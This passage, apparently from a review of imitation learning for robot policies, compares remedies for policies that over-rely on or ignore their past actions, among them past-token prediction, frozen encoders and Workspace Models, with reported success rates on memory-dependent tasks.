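This could happen when demonstrators solve a task in several ways. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a regression policy tends towards the average, while a diffusion policy picks a side at random. If it picks independently at each of four decisions, it has only a one in eight chance of choosing the same side every time. To stay on one side, it needs to remember which way it was going, and an adversary that doesn't receive the current action would penalise that memory.

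Torne and colleagues train the policy to output the actions from step t−k to step t+h, where k is the length of the history. To save memory, they first train the image encoder with a short history, then freeze it and train the rest of the network with a long one. At run time, the policy can generate several candidate sequences and carry out the one whose past actions best match those the robot took. Choosing among five candidates raised success by about 5 per cent on three difficult tasks.

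As the policy learned to predict more of its past, its ratio approached the expert's and its success rate rose. On four real tasks that require memory, policies trained with past-token prediction averaged 70 per cent success, compared with 15 per cent for policies without history. Policies with history but without past-token prediction scored near zero on three of the four tasks.

Choosing a remedy for a policy from the ratio alone is risky. Suppose the difference between an expert's consecutive actions has a variance of 0.01. A diffusion policy that copies its last action but adds sampling noise with a variance of 0.1 would have a ratio of 0.1, which looks like too little use of the past even though the policy only copies. Swapping the history while keeping the current image, as Lee did with the drone, would reveal the copying.

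With that caution, the two prescriptions suit different policies. Removing the previous action should help when a policy repeats itself more than the expert does, a swap test confirms that it relies on the past action, and the current observations are enough to choose the next action. Predicting past actions should help when a policy keeps changing course and its past actions contain information the task requires. In the mug task, they show which mug the robot has already moved. In the drawer search, they lack the needed information because the arm pulls back in the same way after finding a drawer empty and after failing to grasp the keys. Sobol Mark and colleagues use this difference to explain why past-token prediction raised success from 5 to 40 per cent in the mug task but left it at zero in the drawer search.

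An experiment by Chuang and colleagues complicates the division. They retrained their memory module to predict the previous action instead of the change in action. In dense traffic, the policy completed 47.0 routes, compared with 52.0 with residual prediction and 34.1 with ordinary cloning. Information about the previous action should have harmed this policy, because it was a regression policy. Keeping the history in a separate module that the imitation loss does not train may matter as much as what the module contains.

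Researchers also disagree about whether freezing the encoder helps. Torne and colleagues do not credit it with their success, but Agarwal and colleagues found that it contributed when they reproduced the method. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that freezing lowered the code-entry score from 55.5 to 43.5 per cent, though they tested it with ordinary history and no past-token prediction.

### Learning what to remember

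*Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen et al., 2026) also selects important events but uses the vision-language model only during training. That model marks the small image regions that matter in each demonstration, such as the drawer where someone has put a cube. An encoder compresses the whole history into a vector, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the marked regions from it. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train a diffusion policy on its recent outputs and the robot's joint positions.

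Dashora and colleagues tested Workspace Models on three simulated tasks and one real one. The robot had to drop exactly five cubes into a bowl, remember which drawer held a cube, lift a bar at its balance point after one failed attempt, or divide cubes equally between two boxes. Workspace Models succeeded in 91.5 per cent of trials on average, compared with 66.8 per cent for a keyframe policy modelled on Big Picture Policies. Planning the next movements took 49 milliseconds instead of about 200. None of the three comparison methods used an adversary.

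The keyframe policy often remembered correctly but moved badly. With the bar and the drawers, all its failures were control errors, such as missing a handle. With the cubes, all its failures were counting errors. Dashora and colleagues suspected that the policy was too sensitive to the exact timing of its keyframes. When they randomly shifted the timings during training, the success rate rose, but it fell again when the shifts were too large. Varying the inputs can therefore improve coverage without new demonstrations, as long as the variations resemble what the policy will encounter.

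They are less optimistic than Sobol Mark and colleagues about just collecting more data. In a toy navigation problem, a goal appeared once and the policy had to remember it. A policy given the full history succeeded less often as the delay grew, and its success rate seemed to level off even with more demonstrations.

Dashora and colleagues' encoder also counts against the argument that no loss computed on demonstrations can fix the features. They trained it only on demonstrations, to recover task-relevant information, much as Sobol Mark and colleagues trained features to predict the number of buttons pressed. The encoder had the best results in its comparison, whereas predicting the number of buttons cut the score by two thirds. The difference may be due to the targets. An encoder can guess a count from elapsed time, but it has to retain what it saw to reconstruct an image of the right drawer.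 Nobody has tested this explanation by training both targets on the same task.
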